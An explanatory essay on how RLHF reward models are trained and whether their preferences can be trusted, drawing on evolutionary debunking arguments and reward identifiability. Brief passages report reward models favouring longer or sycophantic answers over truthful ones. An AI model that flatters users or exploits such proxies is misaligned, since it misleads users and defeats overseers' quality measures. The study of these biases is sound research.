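# Whether a reward model's preferences can be justified by its training history

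## What a reward model is and why its training raises a doubt

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these numbers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A training run needs far more judgments of responses than people can supply, and nobody has written a formula for a good summary or a helpful explanation. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a model to predict them, and use that model to score the other responses.

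The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces it from 2017 work on game playing and robotics, through a 2018 essay that proposed dedicated reward models, to a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising text. As the title suggests, a reward model does much the same job as the metrics researchers use to evaluate generated text, except that its score is then used to steer training.

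### From labelled pairs to a score

In the OpenAI project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with Reddit posts. For each post they gathered several summaries from the policy (the language model whose outputs get scored), an earlier version of it, and simpler baselines, along with the summary the post's author had written. Paid labellers then picked the better of two summaries of the same post. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The team released 64,832 of these pairs.

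The team built the reward model from a language model that had already been trained on a large body of text, with some further training in summarising. They added a linear head, a small final layer that converts the model's internal representation of a text into one number. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the same design as the most common one, with the number read at the last token of the response.

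At first the head's weights are random and the number means nothing. It acquires a meaning through a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Because only the difference between scores affects the prediction, the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that the formula remains the usual choice, although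 Lambert warns that it is an approximation and "not a law of nature".

Training then adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss across the dataset. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the labeller chose. If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log(0.27), or 1.31.

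That calculation uses only two scores and a label. The loss rewards agreement with labels and has no term for whether A was accurate, clear, or the better summary in any sense other than that somebody picked it. Stiennon and colleagues accordingly say that their reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers".

### What developers do with the score

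The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy. In rejection sampling, developers select responses in the same way and then fine-tune the policy on them. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, since a smaller pool makes the selection noisy.

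Reinforcement learning goes further. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over and over. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the starting policy. The penalty grows as π gives a response more probability than π₀ does, and β sets its strength. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers who add the penalty for the second reason are conceding that they trust the reward model's score only for outputs similar to its training data.

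The procedure can work well within that range. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43%.

### Good by what standard?

Those percentages report what labellers preferred, and it is tempting to read them as reports of quality. But "output quality" is an incomplete phrase until someone names a standard, and a score could follow any of at least three:

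- **Rater approval:** what the people who labelled the data, or people like them, picked under the conditions in which they worked.
- **Informed judgement:** what careful judges with relevant knowledge and enough time would pick.
- **Checked correctness:** what passes a test that does not depend on anyone's taste, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a program that runs.

A toy comparison in Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, shows how rater approval, informed judgment and an automated check can give different results. One answer reads "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the annotator prefers it. An informed judge would want to check the date and might choose either answer, since the user may have wanted only one word. A check that searches for the word "Paris" passes both answers, so it cannot rank them.

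The gap between rater approval and informed judgement has caused trouble in practice. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose summaries looked good to the labellers but fairly poor to the researchers. In their own project they supervised labellers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on each labeller's work. Afterwards labellers agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). So the gap can nearly close, at least for short summaries and with thousands of hours of labelling. But researchers still disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs, which limits how precisely anyone can say what informed judgement favours.

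Annotators can also approve of incorrect responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators reward sycophantic responses, which agree with what the user already believes, and that a model trained on these preferences can favour the sycophantic response over the truthful one.

Developers use checks to some extent. For a maths problem they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and for an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" a few lines of code can supply the label. Some reward models learn from a correct-or-incorrect mark on each response instead of from pairs. But Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and no program can settle which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Gehrmann points out that a general-purpose reward model also has to score things like whether a refusal was appropriate, which depends on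 the application and on the policies of the organisation running it.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) prefer the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values". A reward model can be an excellent training target and still be a poor guide to quality by the standard its user had in mind.

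### A model that prefers longer answers

Some reward models prefer longer answers, where "prefer" means only that they give them higher scores. Their developers trained them on data in which longer answers usually won. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets and trained a reward model on each.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer won | Reward model agreed with label | Correlation of score with length |
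|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form questions) | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Prompts that asked a model for better or worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlations were measured across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they are not just a result of some questions needing longer answers. In the WebGPT data, the preference for longer responses is slight, but the scores still correlate strongly with length.

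A little arithmetic shows why training would produce such a preference. A reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would minimise its loss on the RLCD data by scoring the longer answer about 0.54 higher, because sigmoid(0.54) is about 0.63, the rate at which longer answers won. Its average loss would drop from 0.69, the value for scoring both answers equally, to 0.66. This result doesn't depend on why the longer answers won.

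Longer answers could have won for at least two reasons. They may have contained more of what the user needed, which would make length a rough but useful sign of quality. Singhal and colleagues allow for this, since a longer answer may well be more informative. Or labellers may have been in a hurry and taken length as a sign of effort. If both explanations lead to the same labels on the same pairs, the loss is the same and, with all else in the training equal, so is the reward model. So if someone asks why they should trust its preference for long answers, telling them that training on preference data produced it gives them no reason to favour the first explanation over the second.

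This doubt is an example of what philosophers call a debunking argument, an argument from what caused a judgement to the conclusion that the judgement has lost its support. It does not imply that long answers are worse, or that the reward model is wrong about any particular pair. A related technical point is that many different reward functions can fit the same preference data.

Some findings suggest that this worry has a basis. When labellers' improvements to a summary also made it shorter, a separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues used to train policies preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The reward model therefore favoured length more than people did. Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a score computed from length alone, in place of a learned reward model. On the WebGPT questions, the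 resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned score. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may share the bias towards length. Still, on this commonly used test, training on length alone worked about as well as training on a score meant to reflect what people value.

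Policies trained by Stiennon and colleagues also wrote longer summaries, but length explains only part of why raters preferred them. When the researchers controlled for length, the raters' preference for the largest policy's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 points but stayed near 65%.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models overcorrect for the bias towards length and penalise verbosity. Developers are still working on the problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of real comparisons in which the human picked the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. A reward model that favours brevity is open to the same doubt as one that favours length, because its training could have produced that preference even if brevity were no better.

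### Whose justification is at issue

Asking whether a reward model's preferences are justified means asking whether people have good reason to infer from "this response scored higher" that "this response is better". An engineer makes that inference when using the scores to train a model, as does a team that filters a dataset with them, or an outsider who hears that a new policy scores higher than the old one. The inference needs support whether or not the reward model has beliefs or reasons of its own. Similarly, a thermometer has no beliefs, but a nurse who acts on its reading needs some reason to think that the reading moves with the patient's temperature.

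Outsiders have often had little evidence for judging reward models. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Public benchmarks have multiplied since, but we still have to ask what a good result on one of them supports.

Some reward models are language models that a developer prompts or trains to write a critique of the responses before giving a verdict, so they seem to offer reasons for their preferences. Lambert judges that they tend to do worse than conventionally trained reward models on benchmarks, but they are cheap to set up and widely used. The same question applies to them. A person can inspect a critique more easily than a bare number, but the critique is also a product of training, and a model that favors longer responses could write a fluent critique praising their thoroughness.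 Agreement between such models does little to show that their verdicts are correct. When Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Yet both models matched the human labels less well than an older model trained specifically for the task.

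## The argument from origins: when a cause undermines a judgement

The doubt about a reward model that prefers long answers resembles an older doubt in moral philosophy, about whether natural selection's influence on human beliefs about right and wrong undermines those beliefs. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over when such a cause undermines a judgement, and much of what they have worked out also applies to reward models.

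### A pill and a coin

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* discusses at length a popular illustration from the philosopher Richard Joyce. One pill makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another makes them believe he won. A man who has always believed that Napoleon lost learns that someone once slipped him the first pill. Napoleon did lose, so the discovery doesn't show that the belief is false. But the pill would have given the man the same belief if Napoleon had won. Once he knows about the pill, he has no grounds for the belief until he checks a history book.

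Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, tell a similar story about baobab trees and call the discovery an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a judgement without showing that the judgement is false. Evidence that Napoleon won would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater gives the man reason to return to the position he would have been in without the pill, but no reason to adopt the opposite view.

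Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. *Causal premise:* some process explains a person's belief.
2. *Epistemic premise:* that process is "off track", which means that it does not follow the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the cause of the belief clearly undermines it. A cause can do this without being random. Kahane also describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much. Her admiration is perfectly predictable, but nobody can learn anything about her son from it.

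An obvious objection is that this confuses causes with reasons, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Kahane's example is a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from an agonising skin disease. Even if the hypothesis is right, it would be absurd to reject the ideas on that ground, because a critic has to find something wrong with Marx's arguments.

Kahane agrees about Marx but still thinks that origins can matter, as they do with the coin. The cases differ in how much the off-track cause explains. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't discredit relativity, because the physics still explains why he believed it. An off-track cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for a cause that does track the truth, and only if the person hasn't found good reasons for the belief since. If the skin disease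 set Marx thinking about alienation and he then found sound arguments, those arguments support the belief from that point on. Similarly, if a developer chooses a reward model because it was free to download and then tests it thoroughly, the bad reason for choosing it doesn't invalidate the test.

### Natural selection as the suspicious cause

Street (2006) gives the most discussed argument of this type in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to approach, for example, would leave few descendants. Selection influenced people's values indirectly, by acting on basic tendencies that humans share with other animals,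 and these tendencies later shaped reflective judgements. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that they should kill another male's offspring.

Street then asks realists how these selective pressures relate to the truth about value. If there is no relation, letting evolution shape one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Realists may answer that humans have since corrected their values by careful reflection. Street replies that such reflection always tests some value judgements against others, so if all of them are contaminated, so are the ones used to do the testing.

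The other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgement that one should return favours became common because it made people behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement would have had this effect whether or not it was true. Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly the better scientific explanation, partly because it does not need to posit independent truths about value. However, Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the objections to a tracking relation are flawed.

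The adaptive link has a close counterpart in training. A preference for long answers survives training because it lowers the loss, whether or not long answers are better.

### The argument about a reward model

Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B. The argument then runs:

1. Training explains why the reward model prefers A.
2. Training would have produced that preference whichever response was better.
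3. If a process would have produced a preference whichever response was better, the preference is no reason to think that the preferred response is better.
4. So the reward model's preference is no reason to think that A is better.

Premise 1 is hard to deny if "training" includes the pretraining of the base model. Premise 3 is the principle drawn from the pill example. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2.

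Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "better" means. If it means rater approval, the premise is usually false, because training fits the scores to what raters approved. Kahane makes a parallel point about ethics, that debunking arguments seem to assume moral truths are independent of our attitudes, because otherwise there is nothing for our attitudes to get wrong. The argument about reward models is therefore a problem mainly for people who want the score to follow informed judgement or checked correctness.

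Even by those standards, the usual evidence for premise 2 supports only a weaker claim. If hurried labellers could have supplied the same labels as careful ones, it follows that training *could* have produced the preference even if A were worse, but not that it *would* have, as premise 2 claims.

### "Could have" and "would have"

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the difference. Let P(A) be the probability that A is better before anyone looks at the score, and P(B) the probability that B is. Then:

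P(A better, given that the model prefers A) = P(A) × p / [P(A) × p + P(B) × q]

Here p is the probability that the model prefers A if A is better, and q is the probability that it prefers A if B is better. With a prior of 0.5 for each response, the results are:

| p (A is better) | q (B is better) | Probability that A is better, after seeing the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
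| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the model favours A whichever response is better, perhaps because A is longer, so its preference doesn't help the user judge which is better. In the bottom row, the same preference is decent evidence that A is better.

"Training could have produced this preference even if B were better" means only that q is above zero. This is true of all three rows and of every fallible instrument. Nurses still use thermometers, for example, even though a thermometer can show a fever in a healthy patient. The debunking argument's conclusion follows only if q is as high as p.

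A causal explanation of the preference doesn't determine either number. "The developers fitted this model to preference pairs by minimising a loss" could be true of the model in any row. So could a much longer description listing every change to the weights, unless somebody also worked out how the preference would have differed if the other response had been better.

A user may not know which row they are in. If they think the top and bottom rows equally likely, p is 0.8 and their estimate of q is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5. The probability that A is better is then 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.62. The doubt removes much of the support they would have had from a model they knew to be in the bottom row, but not all of it. This calculation doesn't settle whether an even split is a sensible starting point for a reward model nobody has tested. Philosophers dispute a similar question in the moral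 case.

### When explanations compete

People make a similar leap from causes when they argue about whether language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies in those arguments. It concerns mentality rather than the quality of reward models, but the distinction is useful here too.

A superfluity argument is meant to show that an explanation is unnecessary. For example, a language model learned from text full of human descriptions of experience, so we don't need to suppose it has experiences to explain why it describes them. An exclusion argument is meant to show that an explanation cannot apply, because the system's history or workings lack something essential. Some critics hold, for example, that language models cannot understand text because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

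Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation must be the better one. They think people often overlook the first condition. Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic task, so "it just predicts the next word" does not rule out reasoning.

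The claim that a reward model "just learned to match the labels" has the same weakness, because if labellers preferred accurate answers, the model may have learned to match the labels by picking up on accuracy. By contrast, "it responds only to length" competes with "it responds to accuracy", and it predicts that padding an answer will raise the score and correcting a date will not change it. "Training produced it" predicts neither result. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar complaint, that talk of next-word prediction can explain any output after the fact. Debunking a reward model's preference therefore requires a specific rival explanation.

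An exclusion argument has to rule out every way that training could have led a reward model to favour correct answers. Showing that the labellers had no way of checking dates, for example, is not enough to show that the model's scores don't depend on which dates are correct. The reward model began as a pretrained language model, which may have learned the dates before any labeller saw a response. Labels that slightly favoured correct answers, for whatever reason, might be enough to connect that knowledge to the score. Grzankowski and colleagues find the same difficulty with the arguments about minds, which often require someone to prove a negative.

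### Two ways to understand "tracking"

Sinclair finds considerable agreement on a minimal definition of "off track": a process does not track the truth if we can explain the resulting judgements without assuming that they are true. But judgements produced by such a process can still be justified. Most of us are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why we believe it today.

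Philosophers have proposed stronger conditions, and two of them apply neatly to reward models:

- **Sensitivity:** if the judgement were false, the person or system would not have made it.
- **Safety:** the judgement could not easily have been false, given how the person or system made it.

A preference can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a user asks when the Peace of Westphalia was signed. Response A gives the correct year, 1648, with some background, and response B is shorter and vague. A reward model that only detects length prefers A. It would still have preferred A if A had said 1658, even though A would then have been the worse answer, so the preference isn't sensitive to that error. But if the language model that writes these responses almost never gets a date wrong, the preference for the fuller answer could not easily have been mistaken, and so it is safe. If the responses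 came from a language model that invents dates, the preference would no longer be safe, although the reward model would be the same.

Whether a preference is sensitive depends on how we imagine A being worse. If A would most likely be worse by leaving something out, it would also be shorter, and the length detector would register the change. Sinclair says that such "what if" claims are notoriously hard to assess, and he doubts that justification requires sensitivity at all. People can have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false, but a false belief is never sensitive, since the person holds it even though it is false.

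In the Bayes example, sensitivity is roughly a low q, and safety is roughly a high probability that A is better once the reward model has preferred it. That probability can be high even if the reward model contributes nothing. Suppose A comes from a strong language model and B from a weak one, so that A is better 95% of the time, and the reward model always prefers A because of how the strong model formats lists. The preference will be right 95% of the time, but the user could have been 95% confident in A before looking at the score. A good record on one set of pairs is therefore not enough to show that a reward model can distinguish good responses from bad ones.

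### Who has to prove what

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova criticises these arguments in ethics for switching between two principles. One forbids keeping a belief without good reason to think it true, and the other requires giving up a belief if there is good reason to think it mistaken. She compares the difference to that between presuming guilt and presuming innocence.

In both principles, "good reason" has to mean an independent reason, because otherwise people could defend a belief by repeating it. With that requirement, the stricter principle undermines far too many beliefs. People can check their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside everything they have learned through the senses, they cannot show that the senses are reliable. They would also have to give up their belief in evolution. The argument from biology therefore becomes an argument for general scepticism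 that does not depend on biology.

So Vavova thinks that debunkers should use the milder principle and produce evidence of error, but she argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. To show that evolution made our moral beliefs mistaken, they have to show that the beliefs it favours differ from the true ones, which they cannot do without assuming something about which moral beliefs are true. But if they allow moral assumptions, a realist can reply that pain is bad and survival is good, which are the beliefs we would expect evolution to produce.

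She concludes that the more a debunking argument tries to undermine, the weaker it tends to be, and she gives an example of a modest one that works. In a study of hiring, people reading otherwise identical CVs favoured applicants with stereotypically white names. Anyone who thinks names are irrelevant to the job has reason to distrust those judgements, even without an evolutionary explanation of them.

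The argument about reward models is modest in this sense, because a person who doubts a model's preference for long answers can still use everything they know about history, arithmetic and good writing to look for mistakes. Vavova's bind is therefore not an objection to the argument. But her demand for evidence does count against any version that shows only that training could have gone wrong.

It is less clear that a reward model should be trusted until there is evidence against it. Vavova objects to the stricter principle because it would undermine all our beliefs at once, but demanding positive evidence of reliability from a single instrument would not. A hospital can refuse to use uncalibrated thermometers without having to doubt the senses. Someone about to train a language model on millions of scores can reasonably apply the stricter principle to the reward model alone.

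Debunkers also have a reply on the moral case. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, imagines explorers who meet an alien people much like humans. Large areas of the aliens' planet are empty because everyone feels a strong obligation to keep out. When asked why, the aliens say anyone can tell that the areas are forbidden. The explorers find lead deposits and work out that the areas were once radioactive. Ancestors who felt an aversion to them avoided damage to the genes they passed on. Koon thinks that the aliens should obviously stop trusting their sense that the areas are forbidden once they learn this, and that only a debunking argument can explain why.

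Koon's version of the argument includes a premise that Joyce and Street leave implicit: we cannot use another faculty with a less suspect history to confirm that our moral sense is reliable. If we could, the suspect origin of our moral sense would matter much less.

### Lucky overlaps, overreach and reliability

Some realists accept that moral truths had no part in causing our moral beliefs but deny that any match between the two must be due to chance. They point to a third factor that connects them. As Vavova reports, David Enoch starts from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution leads creatures to value survival, and so towards a true belief, even though the belief's truth has no part in causing it. Street objects that this assumes one of the beliefs in question.

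A third factor could help justify the preferences of a reward model that detects only length, because useful detail makes answers both longer and better. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a model that always prefers the longer one will be right 60% of the time without detecting quality. This defence need not be circular, because people can check the 60% figure by judging the answers themselves. It is limited, however, because the model has no basis for choosing between equally long answers, and a user who can already see which answer is longer learns nothing more from the score.

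Another reply is that debunking arguments are hard to confine to their intended targets. Kahane makes this reply to the philosophers Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution explains why people recoil from pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They conclude that we should distrust the intuition and favour utilitarianism, which tells us to do whatever produces the most good overall. But evolution plausibly also explains our concern for other people, which utilitarianism extends to everybody. If the intuition is discredited by its evolutionary origin, the same reasoning threatens that concern.

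The equivalent for reward models would be that training shapes every preference, so the argument discredits all of them, including a preference for correct sums over incorrect ones. It would also count against the human critic's taste in prose, which has its own history. Debunkers can answer that not all histories are alike. Koon contrasts the moral sense with vision: selection favoured eyes that gave an accurate picture of food and predators, so the explanation of why we have them includes their accuracy. Similarly, if developers label pairs of programs by running them, correctness is part of the history of the resulting preferences. This is a good answer, but it means that a debunker has to examine how each preference arose instead of treating all training as equally suspect.

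The last reply comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. A reliabilist can say that origins matter only as evidence of reliability. If a reward model ranks responses well, its odd history does not count against its rankings, and a user who relies on it may have justified beliefs without knowing why the scores are good.

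Kahane accepts that, on some views of justification, an off-track influence does not undermine a belief's justification while the believer is unaware of it. But he thinks that, on any plausible view, becoming aware of the influence does undermine it. Koon considers a related objection, that the aliens may have had no justification to lose if their sense of the forbidden was unreliable all along. He replies that it was reasonable for them to trust that sense before the explorers spoke, but not afterwards. The same holds for people who use reward models. Reliabilism explains what would make their trust well placed, but an engineer choosing between two reward models needs evidence about which is reliable.

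### When the raters' own values are in doubt

All of this rests on the assumption that human judgement, at least when careful, can serve as a standard, which Dale and Saad also question. They are concerned with the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values. Researchers often assume that these values are human preferences. If evolution shaped those preferences with no regard for what is right, an AI system that followed them perfectly would share their faults.

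Dale and Saad begin with the argument, which they call ambitious, that our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken because evolution produced them without tracking moral truth. If so, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI system. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgement and so equally suspect.

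Dale and Saad do not endorse the argument. They say that arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more sensible to reject such an argument than to overhaul most of what we believe. Narrower arguments could still cause trouble. For example, one that discredited our belief in the special moral standing of humans would leave a gap wherever an AI system had to weigh human interests against those of AIs. They also note that even an unsound argument can matter, because an engineer with misleading evidence that the ambitious argument is correct should not simply build her own values into the system.

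How far this argument affects a reward model depends on what the model is scoring. Evolution's influence on human values might be a reason to doubt the raters' verdict on two answers about how much people owe to strangers or to animals, but it is no reason to doubt that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648. On moral questions like these, a reward model could match its raters on every pair of answers and still have inherited a mistake from them.

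### What people can check about a reward model

Moral debunkers have to reconstruct a history that nobody recorded. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculation, though of the least controversial kind she could find. Kahane says debunkers' explanations are far from establishing the causal premise, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about both Street's and Joyce's hypotheses. These details matter to the philosophy, as Hopster (2018) argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* in response to those who treat them as a side issue.

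The developers of a reward model can study the origins of its preferences much more easily than anyone can study the evolutionary origins of human judgements. They have the preference pairs and can count how often the longer answer won. They may be able to find out who the labellers were and how long they spent on each pair. They can also retrain the model with different labels and see which preferences change, while no one can rerun human evolution. Outsiders can do less because developers often keep their data private. The base model's pretraining text may also be too large for anyone, including the developers, to examine closely.

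Whether people can check the model's preferences independently matters at least as much. Koon's argument needed the premise that no independent faculty can confirm that our moral sense is reliable. The corresponding premise is false for many of the responses a reward model scores, because people can run a program, redo a sum or look up a date. They can then see how often the model preferred the response that failed, which gives them estimates of p and q for responses of that type. But when the responses are two condolence letters, the best available check is another person's judgement, which also has a history.

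## What preference data can and cannot determine

The argument from training history relies on the claim that the same labels could have produced good preferences or bad ones. If the reward model is simple enough, we can calculate how much about its preferences the labels leave undetermined.

### Two features that always go together

Suppose a reward model registers only two features of a response and adds them up:

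r = a × quality + b × length

Suppose also that in every training pair, one answer is one unit better than the other and one unit longer. The better answer then scores a + b higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a probability of sigmoid(a + b) of being chosen. If labellers chose the better answer 90% of the time, training brings a + b to about 2.2, because sigmoid(2.2) is 0.90. The labels don't determine how to divide the 2.2 between a and b.

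The division matters when the reward model scores a discordant pair, in which the shortcut feature favours the worse response. If the better response is one unit shorter, the difference between the scores is a − b.

| a (quality) | b (length) | Better answer's probability, training pairs | Better answer's probability, discordant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.65 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
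| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All five models have the same training loss. The top one measures quality very well, and the bottom one measures only length. If the weights can be negative, the range is even wider.

More data of the same kind would not determine a − b. Increasing the number of pairs from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard error on a + b from about 0.03 to about 0.003, but a − b could still be anything. This is a numerical example of the debunking argument's "could have" claim. It doesn't establish the "would have" claim, because the labels fit the top and bottom rows equally well.

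Pairs in which the better answer is shorter would separate the weights. If labellers chose the better answer in 75% of them, a − b would be 1.1, which together with a + b = 2.2 gives a = 1.65 and b = 0.55. Pairs of equally long answers would also work, because they measure a directly. Pairs in which one answer is two units better and two units longer would not work, because they only measure a + b again.

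Real data are rarely as bad as this example. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, for instance, many shorter answers won. But the estimate of a − b may depend on a few discordant pairs. If 1% of 10,000 pairs are discordant, the standard error on a − b is about 0.23, roughly seven times the error on a + b.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give a general condition, called latent positivity, for separating features. Every combination of the features that affect the reward must have some chance of appearing in the data. The two-feature model requires less because it assumes that the effects of quality and length on the reward add up. In one of their examples, a summary should ideally be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a developer would need both concise and wordy responses to each kind of task.

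What preference data can determine also depends on who does the labelling. Suppose medical experts ask most of the specialised questions and also like answers full of jargon. If the dataset doesn't record which labellers are experts, a reward model may learn that specialised questions should be answered with jargon, when the preference comes from the people who asked them.

### What perfect data would determine

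The problems so far come from missing comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask what a developer could recover if no comparisons were missing. They consider an agent that moves from state to state and earns a reward for each move. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. Labellers compare runs, and the probability that they prefer one to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns in place of scores and a known factor for labeller noise.

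With infinitely many comparisons, they prove the following:

- If labellers compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single moves, the comparisons determine the reward for every move that can occur. Only the rewards for impossible moves remain open.
- If labellers compare only complete runs from a starting state, the comparisons also leave open how the reward is spread over the steps. Credit can shift from one step to another, provided that the return of every run changes by the same amount. They also say nothing about moves that no run can reach.

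These results hold because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If labellers choose one run over another 73% of the time, its return must be higher by 1. The same is true of a model that scores whole responses. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, the choice probabilities determine the difference in score between any two responses to a prompt, so the scores are fixed except for a constant that can vary from prompt to prompt.

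Comparisons can show how much better one run is than another only if labellers sometimes make mistakes. The more often labellers choose the worse run, the closer the two runs are. Labellers who never erred would reveal only the order, so perfect comparisons determine less than noisy ones, as Skalse and colleagues show. But the errors have to take the assumed form, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the difference.

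The guarantee thus needs infinite data, a comparison of every pair, and labellers who follow the formula. No real dataset fully meets these conditions, and the two-feature example shows what can happen when some pairs are never compared. Skalse and colleagues list finite data and inaccurate assumptions about labellers as limits of their analysis.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Several reward functions may fit the same data. This is a problem only if they lead to different results, which depends on how the developer uses the score.

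Labellers compared answers to the same prompt, so their labels don't determine what constant to add to all of a prompt's scores, or whether a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which one wins in best-of-n sampling or what a policy learns, because all the available responses gain equally. But it can change which responses a team keeps when it filters a dataset for scores above 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the more general point that comparisons between scores are meaningful only for items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

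Doubling every score also doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects. But in reinforcement learning with the penalty described earlier, doubling has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

If preference data give only the order of outcomes, a developer can choose the wrong policy when the policy has to take risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that is easy to adapt to answering questions. Suppose a policy can say "I don't know", which is worth 0, or guess with a 50% chance of being right. A wrong guess is worth −10. If a right guess is worth 11, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and the policy should guess. If a right guess is worth 9, guessing is worth −0.5 on average and the policy should not guess. In both cases, a labeller who never errs prefers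 a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, so the labels are identical. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles would provide the missing information.

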